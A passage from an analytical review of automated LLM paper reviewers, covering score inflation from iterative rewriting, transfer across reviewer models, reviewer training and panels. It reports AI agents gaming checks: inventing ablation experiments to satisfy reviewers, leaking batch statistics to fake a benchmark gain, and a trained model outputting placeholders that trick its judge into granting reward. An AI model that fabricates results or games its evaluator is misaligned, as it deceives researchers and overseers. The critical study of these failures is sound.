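| Repeated rewriting of the abstract only | +0.46 | +0.27 |
| Repeated revision with a fixed set of common edits | +0.90 | +0.55 |
| Full loop | +1.53 | +1.02 |

The third row matters most for research pipelines because its agent worked much as an ordinary pipeline might. It revised the paper over eight rounds with no instruction to game the reviewer, and still achieved more than half of the full loop's gain. A developer could therefore get inflated scores without anyone intending it.

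The most successful strategies changed how the paper presented its contribution. The system kept the results of 49% of rounds that included a new account of how the paper related to earlier work, compared with 28% of rounds that included sentence-level polishing. Most rounds combined several strategies, so these figures don't isolate the effect of each one, but they fit the earlier finding that more sophisticated English barely affects scores.

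One paper's review score rose from 3 to 6 after a rewrite that kept the same two datasets and five methods. The reviewer had complained that two datasets were too few for a leading conference. The rewritten paper called them "complementary data regimes", and the new review listed this as a strength in the same words, although it still mentioned the narrow scope. The rewriting model also added a list of minor limitations to the discussion. Three of the six original criticisms were missing from the new review, and its two new criticisms both came from that list.

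### Did the content really stay the same?

Yang and colleagues say that the scientific content didn't change, but their check supports only a weaker claim. Three people compared 30 pairs of original and rewritten papers without knowing which was which, and rated five aspects of each pair from 0 (materially different) to 2 (the same).

| Aspect | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Experimental setup | 1.93 |
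| Method | 1.87 |
| Core contribution | 1.63 |
| Results and evidence | 1.60 |
| Conclusions and main claims | 0.97 |

Only 20 of the 30 pairs met the team's threshold for preserved content. The experiments seem to have stayed the same, but the claims about them often changed. This isn't surprising, because one permitted strategy was to delete direct admissions that the experiments were insufficient.

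The result still counts against automated reviewers, since stronger claims about the same evidence shouldn't make a paper more acceptable. But some of the edits may have deserved credit. Another strategy was to tone down exaggerated claims, and a fair comparison with earlier work helps readers judge what is new. The 1.21-point gain therefore mixes credit for better writing with unearned credit for the science, and the experiment can't separate the two.

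### Do the gains carry over to other reviewers?

Some of the gains disappeared when a different model reviewed the papers. Each row in this table shows the average gain for papers optimized against one model.

| Optimized against | Reviewed by Claude Sonnet 4 | Reviewed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Reviewed by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.27 | +1.07 | +0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.93 | +1.20 | +0.67 |
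| GPT-5-mini | +0.93 | +0.13 | +0.80 |

Scores rose by an average of 1.42 points with the reviewer used in the loop and 0.88 with the other two, so about 60% of the gain carried over to them. Each reviewer's scores rose most for papers optimized against it. The part of the gain that didn't carry over was probably specific to how one model scores papers. The shared gain could be real improvement or a bias common to all three models.

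These figures are rough. All nine are multiples of one-fifteenth, as five papers with three reviews each would produce. If the sample was that small, the differences between individual cells could easily be noise, though all nine changes would be unlikely to be positive by chance.

### Smaller gains in other experiments

Even one rewrite can raise a paper's score. In what they call "paper laundering", Baumann and colleagues gave a model a paper's source file and an automated review of it, and asked for a better version. This cost about $0.25 per paper. Across 60 ICLR 2026 papers, two rewriting models, three reviewers and four prompts, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10. One of the four prompts told the rewriting model to manipulate the reviewer, so the average doesn't come entirely from ordinary editing.

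Hatzel and colleagues cited this result and tested a stricter version of the method on 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review. Qwen3.6-35B reviewed each paper and edited it in response, repeating this ten times. They also had the model review the unedited papers repeatedly to measure how much scores change by chance.

| Setting | Score rose | Score fell |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27% | 28% |
| Default prompt, adapted from Baumann and colleagues | 31% | 25% |
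| Cosmetic edits only | 36% | 22% |
| Any edits, including invented evidence | 36% | 28% |

Only the cosmetic edits had a statistically significant effect by the team's strict standard, and the effect was small. The 36% figure overstates the share of papers that successfully gamed the reviewer, because 27% rose with no edits at all. The edits increased the share that rose by only about 9 percentage points.

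Selection may explain the difference between this loop and the one with a 1.21-point gain. Hatzel and colleagues applied every edit that passed a check on its type and format, even if the score then fell. Yang and colleagues discarded about two-thirds of their revisions and continued from the best version. Keeping only the revisions that raised the score lets small gains accumulate, so a pipeline that does this is probably more exposed to the Goodhart effect. The two teams also used different models, prompts and papers, so this explanation needs a direct test.

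### Can revision make a paper better?

The ICML survey described earlier suggests that automated feedback can lead to real changes in the research. But the respondents were judging their own papers, and nobody compared the versions blind.

None of the three teams that ran the rewriting experiments reports having people score the papers before and after, so human reviewers might have preferred some of the new versions too. Baumann and colleagues argue against this because they found that the more substantial edits were mostly invented interpretations that the experiments didn't support. Rewriting also made the papers' abstracts and introductions more alike, which would be a drawback even if each paper became easier to read.

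The outcome probably depends most on whether the pipeline can act on a criticism. If a review correctly points out a missing comparison, a pipeline that can run the comparison may end up with a better paper. A pipeline that can only edit text can admit the gap, explain it away or make something up. Automated reviewers often give credit for explaining the gap away, and an admission may lower the score.

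### Does The AI Scientist really improve with newer models?

Yamada and colleagues report that The AI Scientist writes better papers when it runs on newer language models or has a larger budget for experiments. They conclude that future versions will be "substantially more capable". Both trends are based on the Automated Reviewer's scores, so the argument is partly circular.

This isn't direct optimization, because the scores didn't feed back into the papers. The problem is that a rise in score can come from better papers or from a change in the reviewer's error:

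change in score = change in quality + change in error

The conclusion about quality holds only if the reviewer's error stayed about the same from one generation of models to the next. Testing the reviewer on human-written papers can't show whether it did. Newer models may be better at the kind of framing that raises scores, and their mistakes may be harder to spot in the text. The trend across models is statistically significant (*p* < 0.00001), but a change in the reviewer's error could still explain it.

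A larger budget adds a selection problem, because the system tries more versions of an experiment and a model picks the most promising ones to continue. As in the best-of-20 example, this selection should improve the papers, but the scores will exaggerate the improvement if the model that picks the experiments and the model that reviews the paper make similar mistakes.

Newer models probably produce at least somewhat better papers, since they are much better at writing code, but it is unclear how much better. Rewriting a paper can by itself add a point to its automated score, so a rise of about that size is weak evidence of better research.

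The human workshop reviews independently check the quality of the papers, but not the trend. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers were machine-written, but not which ones. The developers had chosen their three submissions for topic, working code and correct formatting, so they hadn't simply picked the Automated Reviewer's favorites. The successful paper ranked in the top 45% of submissions, which shows that the system can sometimes write a paper that people consider good enough for a workshop.

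All three papers came from the template-free version of the system at one point, so they can't show whether newer models or bigger budgets help. The blind human review suggested earlier could settle this if it covered papers from several generations of models. If the human scores rose as steeply as the automated ones, the circularity would no longer matter.

### Invented experiments in Jr. AI Scientist

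Jr. AI Scientist revises its drafts using reviews from two of The AI Scientist's earlier reviewers, both running on GPT-4o. Ablation studies remove parts of a method one at a time to see which ones matter. Miyai and colleagues report that when the feedback was that a paper needed more thorough ablation studies, the writing agent often made them up, and the review score improved.

The agent received this feedback after the experiments were over, so it could satisfy the reviewer only by changing the text, and the reviewer couldn't check the text against the results files. Miyai and colleagues report that this failure occurred, but not how often.

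One remedy was an explicit instruction not to invent data or results, even if the feedback asked for a new experiment. The other was a detailed, well-organized summary of every real experiment. The summary was particularly important because the agent still tended to invent results when it had the instruction but too little information.

Neither remedy fully solved the problem. The researchers checked the three selected papers against the code and results and found that two described minor experiments that had never taken place. The invented experiments were in the secondary analyses, where a reader is less likely to notice them than in the main results. The papers also drew conclusions that their figures didn't support.

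This seems to conflict with Hatzel and colleagues' finding that allowing the editing model to invent evidence barely raised scores. But the model rarely did so and mostly added detail about methods instead. The risk of fabrication therefore depends on the model and on what the review requests, and banning fabrication in the prompt is not enough to prevent it.

The same pipeline also had a Goodhart effect before any reviewer was involved. Its coding agent had up to 50 attempts to beat the original method's benchmark result. In one project, the task was to separate images of familiar categories from images of unfamiliar ones, and the test program processed each group in separate batches. While searching for a higher benchmark result, the agent often adjusted the images' scores using the average of each batch, which leaked information about the correct answer and produced a false improvement.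 Miyai and colleagues say that an expert would spot this mistake immediately.

### Which safeguards would help?

One option is a held-out reviewer, a model that scores the final papers but plays no part in selecting or revising them. If scores rise with the pipeline's own reviewer but not with the held-out one, the gain is probably specific to the first reviewer. How well this works depends on which two models are used. In the transfer test, papers optimized against GPT-5-mini gained 0.80 points with GPT-5-mini but only 0.13 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would have been a clear warning. Papers optimized against Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained even more with Claude Sonnet 4 than with the original reviewer, so using Claude Sonnet 4 as the held-out reviewer would have revealed no problem.

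A held-out reviewer from another company is a sensible default, but it can't detect a bias that both models share. DeepReviewer played no part in Jr. AI Scientist's revisions, yet it still gave higher scores to drafts with more false claims. A held-out reviewer also stops being independent if developers keep adjusting the pipeline until its score improves.

Limiting the number of revision rounds is easy and saves money, but most of the inflation happens early, so a limit of five rounds instead of eight would probably change little. A limit of one would prevent more of it, but would also stop the pipeline from checking whether its corrections worked. Even a limit of one wouldn't prevent fabrication, since a single revision is enough to add an invented experiment. It would be more useful to restrict what a revision can change, for example by rejecting any new result that doesn't come from a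 recorded experiment.

Yang and colleagues recommend that developers run the same kind of rewriting test on a reviewer before relying on it. The test takes few resources and is worth running on any reviewer that guides revision. Yang and colleagues also suggest judging soundness from the methods and results first, separately from the quality of the writing. This approach sounds promising, but they didn't test it.

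Human audits are the most reliable of these safeguards, but they take the most work because the auditor has to compare the paper with the code and results. Auditors don't have to check every paper. If 10% of a pipeline's papers contain an invented experiment, and an auditor would always recognize it, checking 22 random papers gives a 90% chance of finding at least one such paper (1 − 0.9²²). The sample should be random, because auditing only the top-scoring papers would give a misleading estimate of the overall error rate. But the top-scoring papers need a separate check before anyone uses them, since selection and revision concentrate the reviewer's mistakes there.

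Audits are more informative if people score both the first and final drafts without knowing which is which. If the automated score rises but the human score doesn't, the extra rounds of revision are only tailoring the paper to the automated reviewer. If the human score falls, the developers should stop the loop and use the earlier draft.

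## Can a model trained on past reviews serve as a training reward?

A model trained on past reviews can serve as a training reward, but there is little evidence that it leads to better papers. *CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, November 2024) introduced the approach. Training against its reviewer model raised the reviewer's scores by only 0.24 points out of 10, and the system made up all its experimental results. When the reviewer picked the best of 100 drafts, it gave the winners an average of 7.02, while human experts gave papers selected this way 4.8.

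### Training the reviewer

Weng and colleagues collected 4,991 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, with over 16,000 reviews. They set aside 782 papers for testing and used 4,189 to fine-tune Mistral-Large-2, an open model with 123 billion parameters. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of one task, in this case papers paired with their real reviews, scores and decisions.

The resulting model, CycleReviewer, simulates several reviewers of the same paper, starting with the harshest and ending with the most generous. It then adds a senior reviewer's summary and a decision. The paper's final score is the average of the simulated reviewers' scores, on a scale from 1 to 10.

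A model trained this way learns the reviewers' tastes along with their judgment. With newer data it would also learn from AI-written reviews, which were common at ICLR by 2026. Weng and colleagues also took source files from the preprint site arXiv where they could, and some of those may be later versions than the ones the reviewers read. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an automated reviewer that avoids this problem by training on initial submissions paired with their original scores.

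### Training the author

The author model, CycleResearcher, comes in versions with 12, 72 and 123 billion parameters. Weng and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 12,696 accepted papers from leading conferences, so that it could turn a list of references and their abstracts into a full paper. They then trained it against the reviewer:

1. The author model receives the reference list of a recent paper and writes three papers from it.
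2. CycleReviewer scores all three.
3. The papers with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair.
4. Training makes the author model more likely to write the winner and less likely to write the loser.
5. The updated model writes new papers for the next round.

There were 4,152 reference lists, and each round used a third of them. Training minimizes a loss based on a method called SimPO, or Simple Preference Optimization, averaged over the pairs:

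loss = −log σ( β log π(*w* | *x*) / |*w*| − β log π(*l* | *x*) / |*l*| − γ ) − λ log π(*w* | *x*)

- *x* is the reference list, *w* is the winning paper and *l* is the losing one.
- π(*w* | *x*) is the probability that the author model writes exactly the winning paper from that list. Its logarithm is a sum over all the paper's tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
- |*w*| is the paper's length in tokens. Dividing by it gives an average per token, so a long paper doesn't look unlikely just because it has more of them.
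- β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference between the two averages.
- γ is the margin by which the winner should lead.
- σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first part of the loss is large when the loser is ahead and close to zero when the winner is far ahead.
- λ is the weight of the last term, which pushes up the winner's own probability. Without this term, the model could reduce the loss by making both papers less likely, as long as the loser's probability fell faster.

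When Weng and colleagues removed the last term, the model produced repetitive text and its average score fell to 4.91, below the 5.12 it had scored before any training against the reviewer.

The loss uses the scores only to decide which paper wins, so a pair with scores of 5.3 and 5.2 counts as much as a pair with scores of 7 and 3. Three papers that one model writes from the same references are probably often close in quality, and when they are, the reviewer's quirks may decide the winner.

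### A small gain from training

CycleReviewer scored the finished system's papers slightly higher than typical human preprints and lower than accepted papers:

| Papers | Average score | Accepted by CycleReviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted conference papers | 5.69 | not reported |
| CycleResearcher, 72 billion parameters | 5.38 | 34% |
| CycleResearcher, 12 billion | 5.36 | 35% |
| Human preprints from September 2024 | 5.24 | 30% |
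| CycleResearcher, 123 billion | 5.15 | 24% |
| The AI Scientist | 4.31 | 0% |

Most of this performance came from imitating accepted papers. The 12-billion-parameter version scored 5.12 after fine-tuning alone, 5.21 with reward training but no repeated rounds, and 5.36 with repeated rounds. Picking the best of 100 drafts raised the average to 7.02, a gain about seven times as large as the 0.24 points from reward training.

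One possible reason for the small gain is that the training step cut papers off at 18,000 tokens for the smallest model and 10,000 for the others. The papers used for fine-tuning averaged 28,000 tokens, so this step may often have left out the results and conclusions.

### Invented results

CycleResearcher ran no experiments during training. Weng and colleagues say they required it to invent the results because real experiments would have slowed training. They add that people or other systems would have to carry out the experiments it designs.

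The reward therefore couldn't depend on whether a finding was true. Training could teach the model to report results the reviewer found convincing, but not to prefer methods that work.

Human readers didn't penalize the invented results much either. Three experts in language processing gave CycleResearcher's papers an average of 2.6 out of 4 for soundness, compared with 2.2 for papers by The AI Scientist, which does run its experiments. The experts had only the text, so they couldn't check the results.

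### Is CycleReviewer more accurate than a human reviewer?

Weng and colleagues report that CycleReviewer's scores have 26.89% lower error than those of individual human reviewers. This is much less impressive than it sounds, because a program that gave every paper the same score could also beat individual reviewers on this measure.

A paper's true merit is unknown, so the evaluation of CycleReviewer uses human reviewers' scores as a stand-in. It sets aside one human score at random and averages the rest. The human error is the distance from the score set aside to that average, and CycleReviewer's error is the distance from its own score to the same average. One formula in the CycleReviewer paper uses the highest of the remaining scores instead, but the explanation and the appendix both use the average, so the formula is probably a mistake.

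The human side of this comparison is a single person's score, while CycleReviewer's score is already an average of several simulated ones. Suppose four people give a paper 3, 5, 6 and 8, and a program gives every paper 5.5:

| Score set aside | Average of the other three | Human error | Error of the constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.33 | 3.33 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 5.67 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 5.33 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
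| 8 | 4.67 | 3.33 | 0.83 |
| Average | | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The constant guess has a 75% lower error without reading the paper. It is lucky here, since 5.5 is exactly this paper's average, but it would often win over a whole conference too. As in the earlier model of review scores, let *Q* be the variance of merit between papers and *E* the variance of a single reviewer's error. With *n* reviewers, the average squared errors are:

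human reviewer: *E* + *E* / (*n* − 1)

constant guess at the overall average: *Q* + *E* / (*n* − 1)

The constant guess does better whenever *Q* is smaller than *E*, that is, when two reviewers' scores correlate at less than 0.5. The published correlations between individual conference reviewers given earlier were all below that, from 0.14 to 0.41.

CycleReviewer may not beat guessing the same score for every paper. Its average squared error was 1.43, compared with 2.34 for individual reviewers. Assuming three reviews per paper, a constant guess would have an error of about 1.9 if reviewers' scores correlated at 0.41, and about 1.3 if they correlated at 0.26.

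The 26.89% figure also doesn't match the paper's results. The reported average errors are 1.16 points for individual reviewers and 0.92 for CycleReviewer, a reduction of 21%.

Weng and colleagues anticipated the objection that CycleReviewer might just give every paper a middling score. They show that its scores are spread much like human scores, with clear highs and lows. This rules out a constant guess, but it doesn't show that the right papers get the high scores, because randomly shuffling the scores among the papers would leave the spread unchanged.

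CycleReviewer's accept and reject decisions are better evidence that it learned something. They matched the conference's decisions 74.2% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini's matched 53.1%, about what it would get by giving almost every paper the same verdict. Individual human reviewers matched 75.4%, but they had an advantage because their own scores had influenced the conference's decisions.

None of these figures measures how well the reviewer works as a reward, because a reward has to rank three drafts by the same model on the same topic, and Weng and colleagues tested the reviewer on human papers on many topics. Low average error is a particularly poor guide, since a reviewer can achieve it by giving every paper the same score, which would give the author model nothing to learn from.

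### How other reviewers scored the papers

The three human experts each read 10 papers by CycleResearcher and 10 by The AI Scientist. CycleReviewer had rated the CycleResearcher papers the best of 100 drafts. In a separate study, Miyai and colleagues used DeepReviewer to score six papers by the 12-billion-parameter version of CycleResearcher.

| Papers | CycleReviewer | Human experts | DeepReviewer |
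|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 | 3.30 |
| CycleResearcher, 12 billion | 5.36 | not tested | 3.92 |
| Same model, best of 100 drafts | 7.02 | 4.8 | not tested |

CycleReviewer scored the selected drafts well above accepted papers, which it scored at 5.69. The three human experts scored the drafts below the average ICLR 2024 submission, which had received about 5.5 from its own reviewers. The experts' strictness could explain some of this gap. But CycleReviewer scored the drafts 2.7 points above The AI Scientist's papers, while the experts scored them only 1.2 points above, so strictness can't explain all of it.

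As in the earlier best-of-20 example, selection accounts for much of the inflation, so the human scores don't show whether training made the papers better or worse. To find out, people would have to compare unselected drafts from before and after training.

DeepReviewer's 3.92 is 1.44 points below CycleReviewer's average for the same model, and the best of the six papers got 5.00. Both reviewers use a scale from 1 to 10, but DeepReviewer generally gives lower scores, and it also scored The AI Scientist's papers about a point lower. CycleResearcher's lead over those papers is 1.05 points with CycleReviewer and 0.62 with DeepReviewer. The smaller lead is consistent with part of the advantage being specific to CycleReviewer, but the samples are tiny and the papers differ. Miyai and colleagues used publicly available papers, which developers often pick for quality, so an ordinary sample might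 have scored lower.

DeepReviewer isn't fully independent either. Some of the same researchers built both reviewers, and both were trained on ICLR reviews. If the reviewers share a bias, it would have raised both scores.

Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the author model could exploit loopholes in the reviewer, for example by repeating patterns that the reviewer overrates. The risk grows over time because the author model keeps changing while the reviewer stays the same. They suggest updating the two together, but that would help only if the updates included new human judgments of the author model's papers. More training on old reviews wouldn't correct the reviewer's errors on those papers.

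### What later reviewer models changed

Later developers mostly tried to make the reviews themselves better. Wu and colleagues describe four of these models:

- OpenReviewer is a small Llama model fine-tuned on 79,000 expert reviews. Its developers chose reviews with varied criticisms and balanced scores, because models without such training tend to be generic and too positive.
- DeepReview splits the work into checking novelty, judging several aspects of the paper, and verifying that the criticisms are reliable. Its reviewer, DeepReviewer, learned from examples that include the reasoning behind a review.
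- REMOR uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from their scores. The reward combines several qualities of a review, including criticism, relevance and practical suggestions.
- ReviewRL supplies related literature along with the paper and rewards both the quality of the review and the consistency of its ratings.

More recent models use additional information. *REM-CTX* (2026) includes rewards for using information about a paper's figures and novelty, though its dataset has only 234 papers. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) argues that DeepReviewer and ReviewRL are limited in how well they can judge novelty because they didn't learn to use tools during training. Its reviewer learns to search the literature while reviewing.

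REMOR, ReviewRL and REM-CTX use reinforcement learning to train the reviewer, whereas CycleResearcher uses a reviewer to train an author model. A reviewer that writes more useful reviews might also provide a better reward, but it would need to be tested against an author model trained to raise its scores. Giving the reviewer figures and related papers also wouldn't stop the author model from inventing results.

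### Rewards for ideas and research plans

Some recent projects train models to propose ideas or plans, with rewards that don't come from a review-trained model. These projects give clearer evidence that models can exploit the reward, and also that training can improve their proposals in the judgment of human evaluators.

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a model that learned to exploit its reward. They gave it research questions taken from accepted papers and rewarded it when a judge with access to the paper's abstract rated its idea as matching the paper's method. The model learned to output placeholders such as "... the answer part ..." instead of an idea. The judge filled in the missing idea itself, rated it as a match, and gave the reward.

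Salimi and colleagues tried over fifty prompts for the judge and tested versions of it on 177 examples labeled by experts. With the original judge, 15% of the rewards were mistaken. The final version, which uses several model calls, made no such mistakes but recognized only 30% of the real matches. It therefore rewarded at most about 53 examples, too few to rule out a 5% error rate. The examples also came from earlier training runs, so they can't include tricks that a model might discover for fooling the new judge.

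Experts then rated ideas for 30 open research questions from 1 to 5. Novelty rose from 2.83 for the original model to 3.43 for the trained one, and effectiveness from 2.93 to 3.38, while feasibility fell from 3.29 to 3.13. The trained model also picked the best of ten ideas for each question, so the gains may not be due entirely to training.

*DeepInnovator* (2026) proposes to prevent exploitation by using one model to comment on an idea and another to score it. The model that writes the ideas then can't raise its score just by repeating phrases from the comments. But it can still learn by trial and error what scores well, so the claim that this design blocks the common forms of exploitation seems too strong.

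Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations instead of reviews. They trained a judge on 720,341 pairs of papers to predict which paper in each pair had more citations, then rewarded another model for ideas that the judge preferred. A panel of three language models preferred the larger trained model's ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time. Training with an untrained judge achieved 73.0%, so training the judge on citations added only 8.5 percentage points. The evaluation relied mainly on language models, and nobody carried out the ideas, so part of the gain could come from preferences that the judges share.

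The best evidence from human evaluation comes from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), which trained a model to write research plans by rewarding plans that met a list of specific requirements. Experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's in 70.0% (±5.3 points) of comparisons, and rated 84% of the requirements as at least necessary for a good plan. Plans may suit this kind of training better than papers because they contain no results for the model to fabricate.

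## Do panels of automated reviewers judge better than one?

Panels of automated reviewers probably judge papers only slightly better than a single automated reviewer does, because the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Given the correlations found on ICLR 2026 papers, averaging five automated reviewers' scores would raise the correlation with a human reviewer's score only from 0.15 to 0.19. Panels are more useful for finding flaws. In the Nature-family study, three models together made 46% of a human reviewer's criticisms, while one model made 27%.

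### Kinds of panel

The simplest panel is one model run several times, as with the Automated Reviewer's five reviews. This reduces random variation but not the mistakes the model makes every time.

Mixing models from different companies should also cancel out some of the quirks unique to one model. Agents4Science did this with its three AI reviewers.

Other developers assign roles to the agents. Wu and colleagues describe MARG, in which a leader coordinates worker agents that each hold part of the paper and expert agents that concentrate on its experiments, clarity or impact. These roles are meant to produce more specific comments than a general request for a review would. MAMORX has an agent that searches scholarly databases to judge novelty, and DIAGPaper tests each criticism against the kind of rebuttal an advocate for the paper would make.

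*Discuss More, Comment Less* (2026) presents RoundtableReview, in which six reviewers with academic and industry perspectives debate a paper. They first review it independently, then cross-examine each other's comments, revise them and vote. The aim is to resolve conflicts and filter out unsupported comments.

A tournament compares items two at a time instead of scoring each one separately. Google's AI co-scientist, which proposes research hypotheses, ranks them this way using Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. With comparisons, a reviewer that would score nearly every paper an 8 has to pick one of the two.

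Many panels end with a meta-reviewer, which is meant to settle disagreements that an average would hide. Teo and colleagues describe a panel called Generative Agent Reviewers, in which three to six reviewers with different characteristics write independent reviews and a meta-reviewer compiles them.

### The AI Scientist's ensemble test

Yamada and colleagues tested how the number of reviews affects the Automated Reviewer's balanced accuracy:

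| Number of reviews | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.77 |

The margins of error are about 0.1, so all of these differences, including the five-point rise, may be due to chance. The six-point drop at three reviews also suggests the test was noisy, because it is hard to see why three reviews would be worse than one unless the meta-review itself does harm.

The larger validation described earlier gives a better estimate of the five-review design's accuracy. Its balanced accuracies of 0.69 and 0.66 are both below the 0.72 for a single review in the small test, so the 0.77 was probably luck.

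The validation doesn't show whether the extra four reviews help, because it has no single-review score on the same papers. The developers could calculate one from the existing data by using only the first of each paper's five reviews. With a margin of ±0.04 on each score, this comparison should detect a gain of about 0.06, and perhaps a smaller one, since both scores would come from the same papers.

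### Why shared errors limit averaging

The benefit of averaging depends on how strongly the reviewers' scores correlate with the target (*r*) and with each other (*ρ*). The target here is a human reviewer's score. The formula takes three steps:

1. Rescale every reviewer's scores to have a variance of 1, and do the same for the target. The average of *k* reviewers then has a covariance of *r* with the target, the same as for one reviewer.
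2. The variance of the average is (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) / *k*. This shrinks as reviewers are added, but never below *ρ*.
3. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the variance gives the correlation between the average and the target:

correlation = *r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

As the panel grows, the correlation approaches *r* / √*ρ*.

Baumann and colleagues provide both inputs from their sample of 60 ICLR 2026 papers. The models' scores correlated with those of individual human reviewers at 0.147, and GPT-5.1's scores correlated with Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.49. Baumann and colleagues also cite an average correlation of 0.48 between the AI reviewers at Agents4Science. The last column below shows the results if the models' scores correlated with each other at 0.14, as the human reviewers' scores did in the sample.

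| Reviewers | Correlation with one human if *ρ* = 0.49 | Correlation with one human if *ρ* = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| No limit | 0.21 | 0.39 |

At the measured correlation, five reviewers achieve most of the possible gain. Repeated reviews from one model probably correlate more strongly than reviews from two companies' models. At a correlation of 0.8, for example, five reviews would produce a gain of only 0.16.

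The formula behind these figures assumes that all reviewers are equally accurate, that every pair correlates equally, and that the panel takes a plain average of rescaled scores. The first assumption was clearly wrong for this sample, because GPT-5.1 correlated with human scores at 0.26 and Claude at 0.12. Their average would correlate at about 0.22, which is worse than GPT-5.1 alone. Claude would have needed a correlation of at least 0.19 to improve the panel. Adding a weaker model for the sake of diversity may make the scores worse.

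The sample is also only 60 papers, so the true correlation between the two models could be anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.66, which would put the ceiling between 0.28 and 0.18, respectively. All the correlations are low partly because the target is a single noisy human score. Given the reliabilities calculated earlier, the ceiling of 0.21 against one human reviewer corresponds to about 0.34 against the average of four, still only half of what a perfect judge would reach.

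Models could agree because they both notice something that people miss, which the formula counts as a failure to match the human score. But some of the agreement is clearly shared bias. In the tone experiment described earlier, all six models preferred confident papers to hedged ones, so averaging their judgments would have kept the preference. Baumann and colleagues argue that human biases are spread across people with different expertise and partly cancel out, while models trained on similar data repeat each other's biases.

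### Does a more varied panel find more flaws?

One reviewer is enough to find a flaw, so a panel that looks for flaws doesn't have to average its reviewers' judgments. Suppose each of five independent reviewers has a 60% chance of noticing a serious error. A majority will notice it 68% of the time, but at least one will notice it 99% of the time. False alarms also add up. If each reviewer wrongly condemns 10% of sound papers, 41% of sound papers will receive at least one false alarm.

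AI reviewers are less independent of each other than human reviewers are. Kim and colleagues compared criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers, counting two as a match if they made the same complaint about the same part. Among pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers, 20.9% matched, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers.

This sixfold gap overstates the difference, because the AI reviews were shorter. Two reviews with four criticisms each form 16 pairs, so even if every criticism matched exactly one in the other review, only 25% of the pairs would match. Multiplying the match rate by the average length of a review gives a fairer comparison. On average, each AI criticism had about 0.9 matches in another AI review (0.209 × 4.2), and each human criticism had about 0.3 in another human review (0.034 × 8.8). The AI reviewers still repeated one another about three times as much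 as the human reviewers did, and the scientists complained about this repetition in 28 of their 260 remarks about weaknesses.

Baumann and colleagues found similar repetition in the text. In the weaknesses and questions sections, AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.84, compared with 0.66 for human reviews. Both models had the same prompt and format, which probably explains some of the similarity. The models also reused stock questions. For example, Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers contained the phrase "how does the method handle".

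Even so, three models from different companies together found considerably more than one. In the Nature-family study, they raised 46% of a human reviewer's criticisms. They raised 59% of the best ones, compared with 36% for a single model. If each model had independently had a 27% chance of raising any given criticism, the three would have raised 61% (1 − 0.73³). Some of the shortfall comes from similarities between the models, and some may come from criticisms that are hard for any reviewer to think of.

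The larger panel also produces more to read. Three reviews contained about 13 criticisms per paper. Based on the scientists' ratings, about two of these would be wrong or unclear.

Part of the gain may come from allowing more comments, whichever model writes them. On Kim and colleagues' benchmark, raising GPT-5.4's limit from five comments to 15 increased its share of the best human criticisms from 27% to 42%, although it wrote only about seven comments on average. This relative gain of about 60% is similar to the gain from using three models instead of one. The tests used different models and selected the best criticisms differently, so they can't show that a longer review is as good as a panel. But a longer review takes little compute, and any test of panels should include it for comparison.

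Litvak's planted-error test also suggests that different systems complement each other, since the best one found 71 of the 100 errors and all of them together found 93. The test doesn't show how many the best system would have found if it had been run as many times as there were systems. Mixing model families seems more promising than repeating one model, but neither Litvak's results nor the Nature-family results include a direct comparison.

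The main evidence for roles is a drop in generic comments. According to *Can LLMs Perform Technical Comprehension of Computer Architecture Papers?* (2026), MARG reduced their share from 60% with a single GPT-4 agent to 29%. This is a large improvement, but a specific comment can still be wrong. MARG also splits the paper between agents to get around limits on how much text a model can read at once, so the roles may not account for all of the improvement.

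Dividing the reading among agents is another way to get a better review. In Teo and colleagues' system, separate agents read the main text and the appendix, then a single agent writes one review. The earlier correlations showed that its scores matched human scores about as well as the five-review Automated Reviewer's, or better. But the two systems also differed in model and web access, so this doesn't show that the panel was unnecessary. Teo and colleagues attribute their system's performance to both the underlying model and the design.

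### Debate and tournaments at equal cost

Debate and tournaments need many more model calls than a single review, so they should be compared with a plain average of reviews that uses the same number of calls. There seems to be no published test of this kind on research papers. The evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Can LLMs Perform Technical Comprehension of Computer Architecture Papers?* cites work in which debate between copies of a model improved factual accuracy and reasoning. *The More the Better?* (2026), which compares single and multiple agents on a financial review task, cites a paper in which, according to its title, single agents did better than multiple agents on multi-hop reasoning, where a question requires several linked steps, when both had equal budgets of thinking tokens.

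Averaging in more reviews soon brings little improvement. Suppose six automated reviewers hold a debate that uses three model calls each, or 18 in total. By the averaging formula, 18 independent reviews would reach a correlation of 0.20 with a human score, compared with 0.19 for six. Debate would therefore be a better use of the other 12 calls even if it improved the reviewers' judgment only slightly.

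Debate may make reviewers agree without making them more accurate. If a discussion raised the correlation among five reviewers' scores from 0.49 to 0.80, each reviewer's own correlation with the human score would have to rise by 19%, from 0.147 to 0.175, just to keep the panel's average as accurate as before. A persuasive but mistaken reviewer could easily make that average less accurate. Developers can check for this by saving the scores from before the discussion and comparing the averages from before and after it with human scores.

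Tournaments have a different weakness in that they produce only a ranking. The winner among 20 poor drafts is still poor, so a pipeline that needs a quality threshold has to score the winner separately. Tournaments also don't remove the judge's biases, such as a preference for confident prose.

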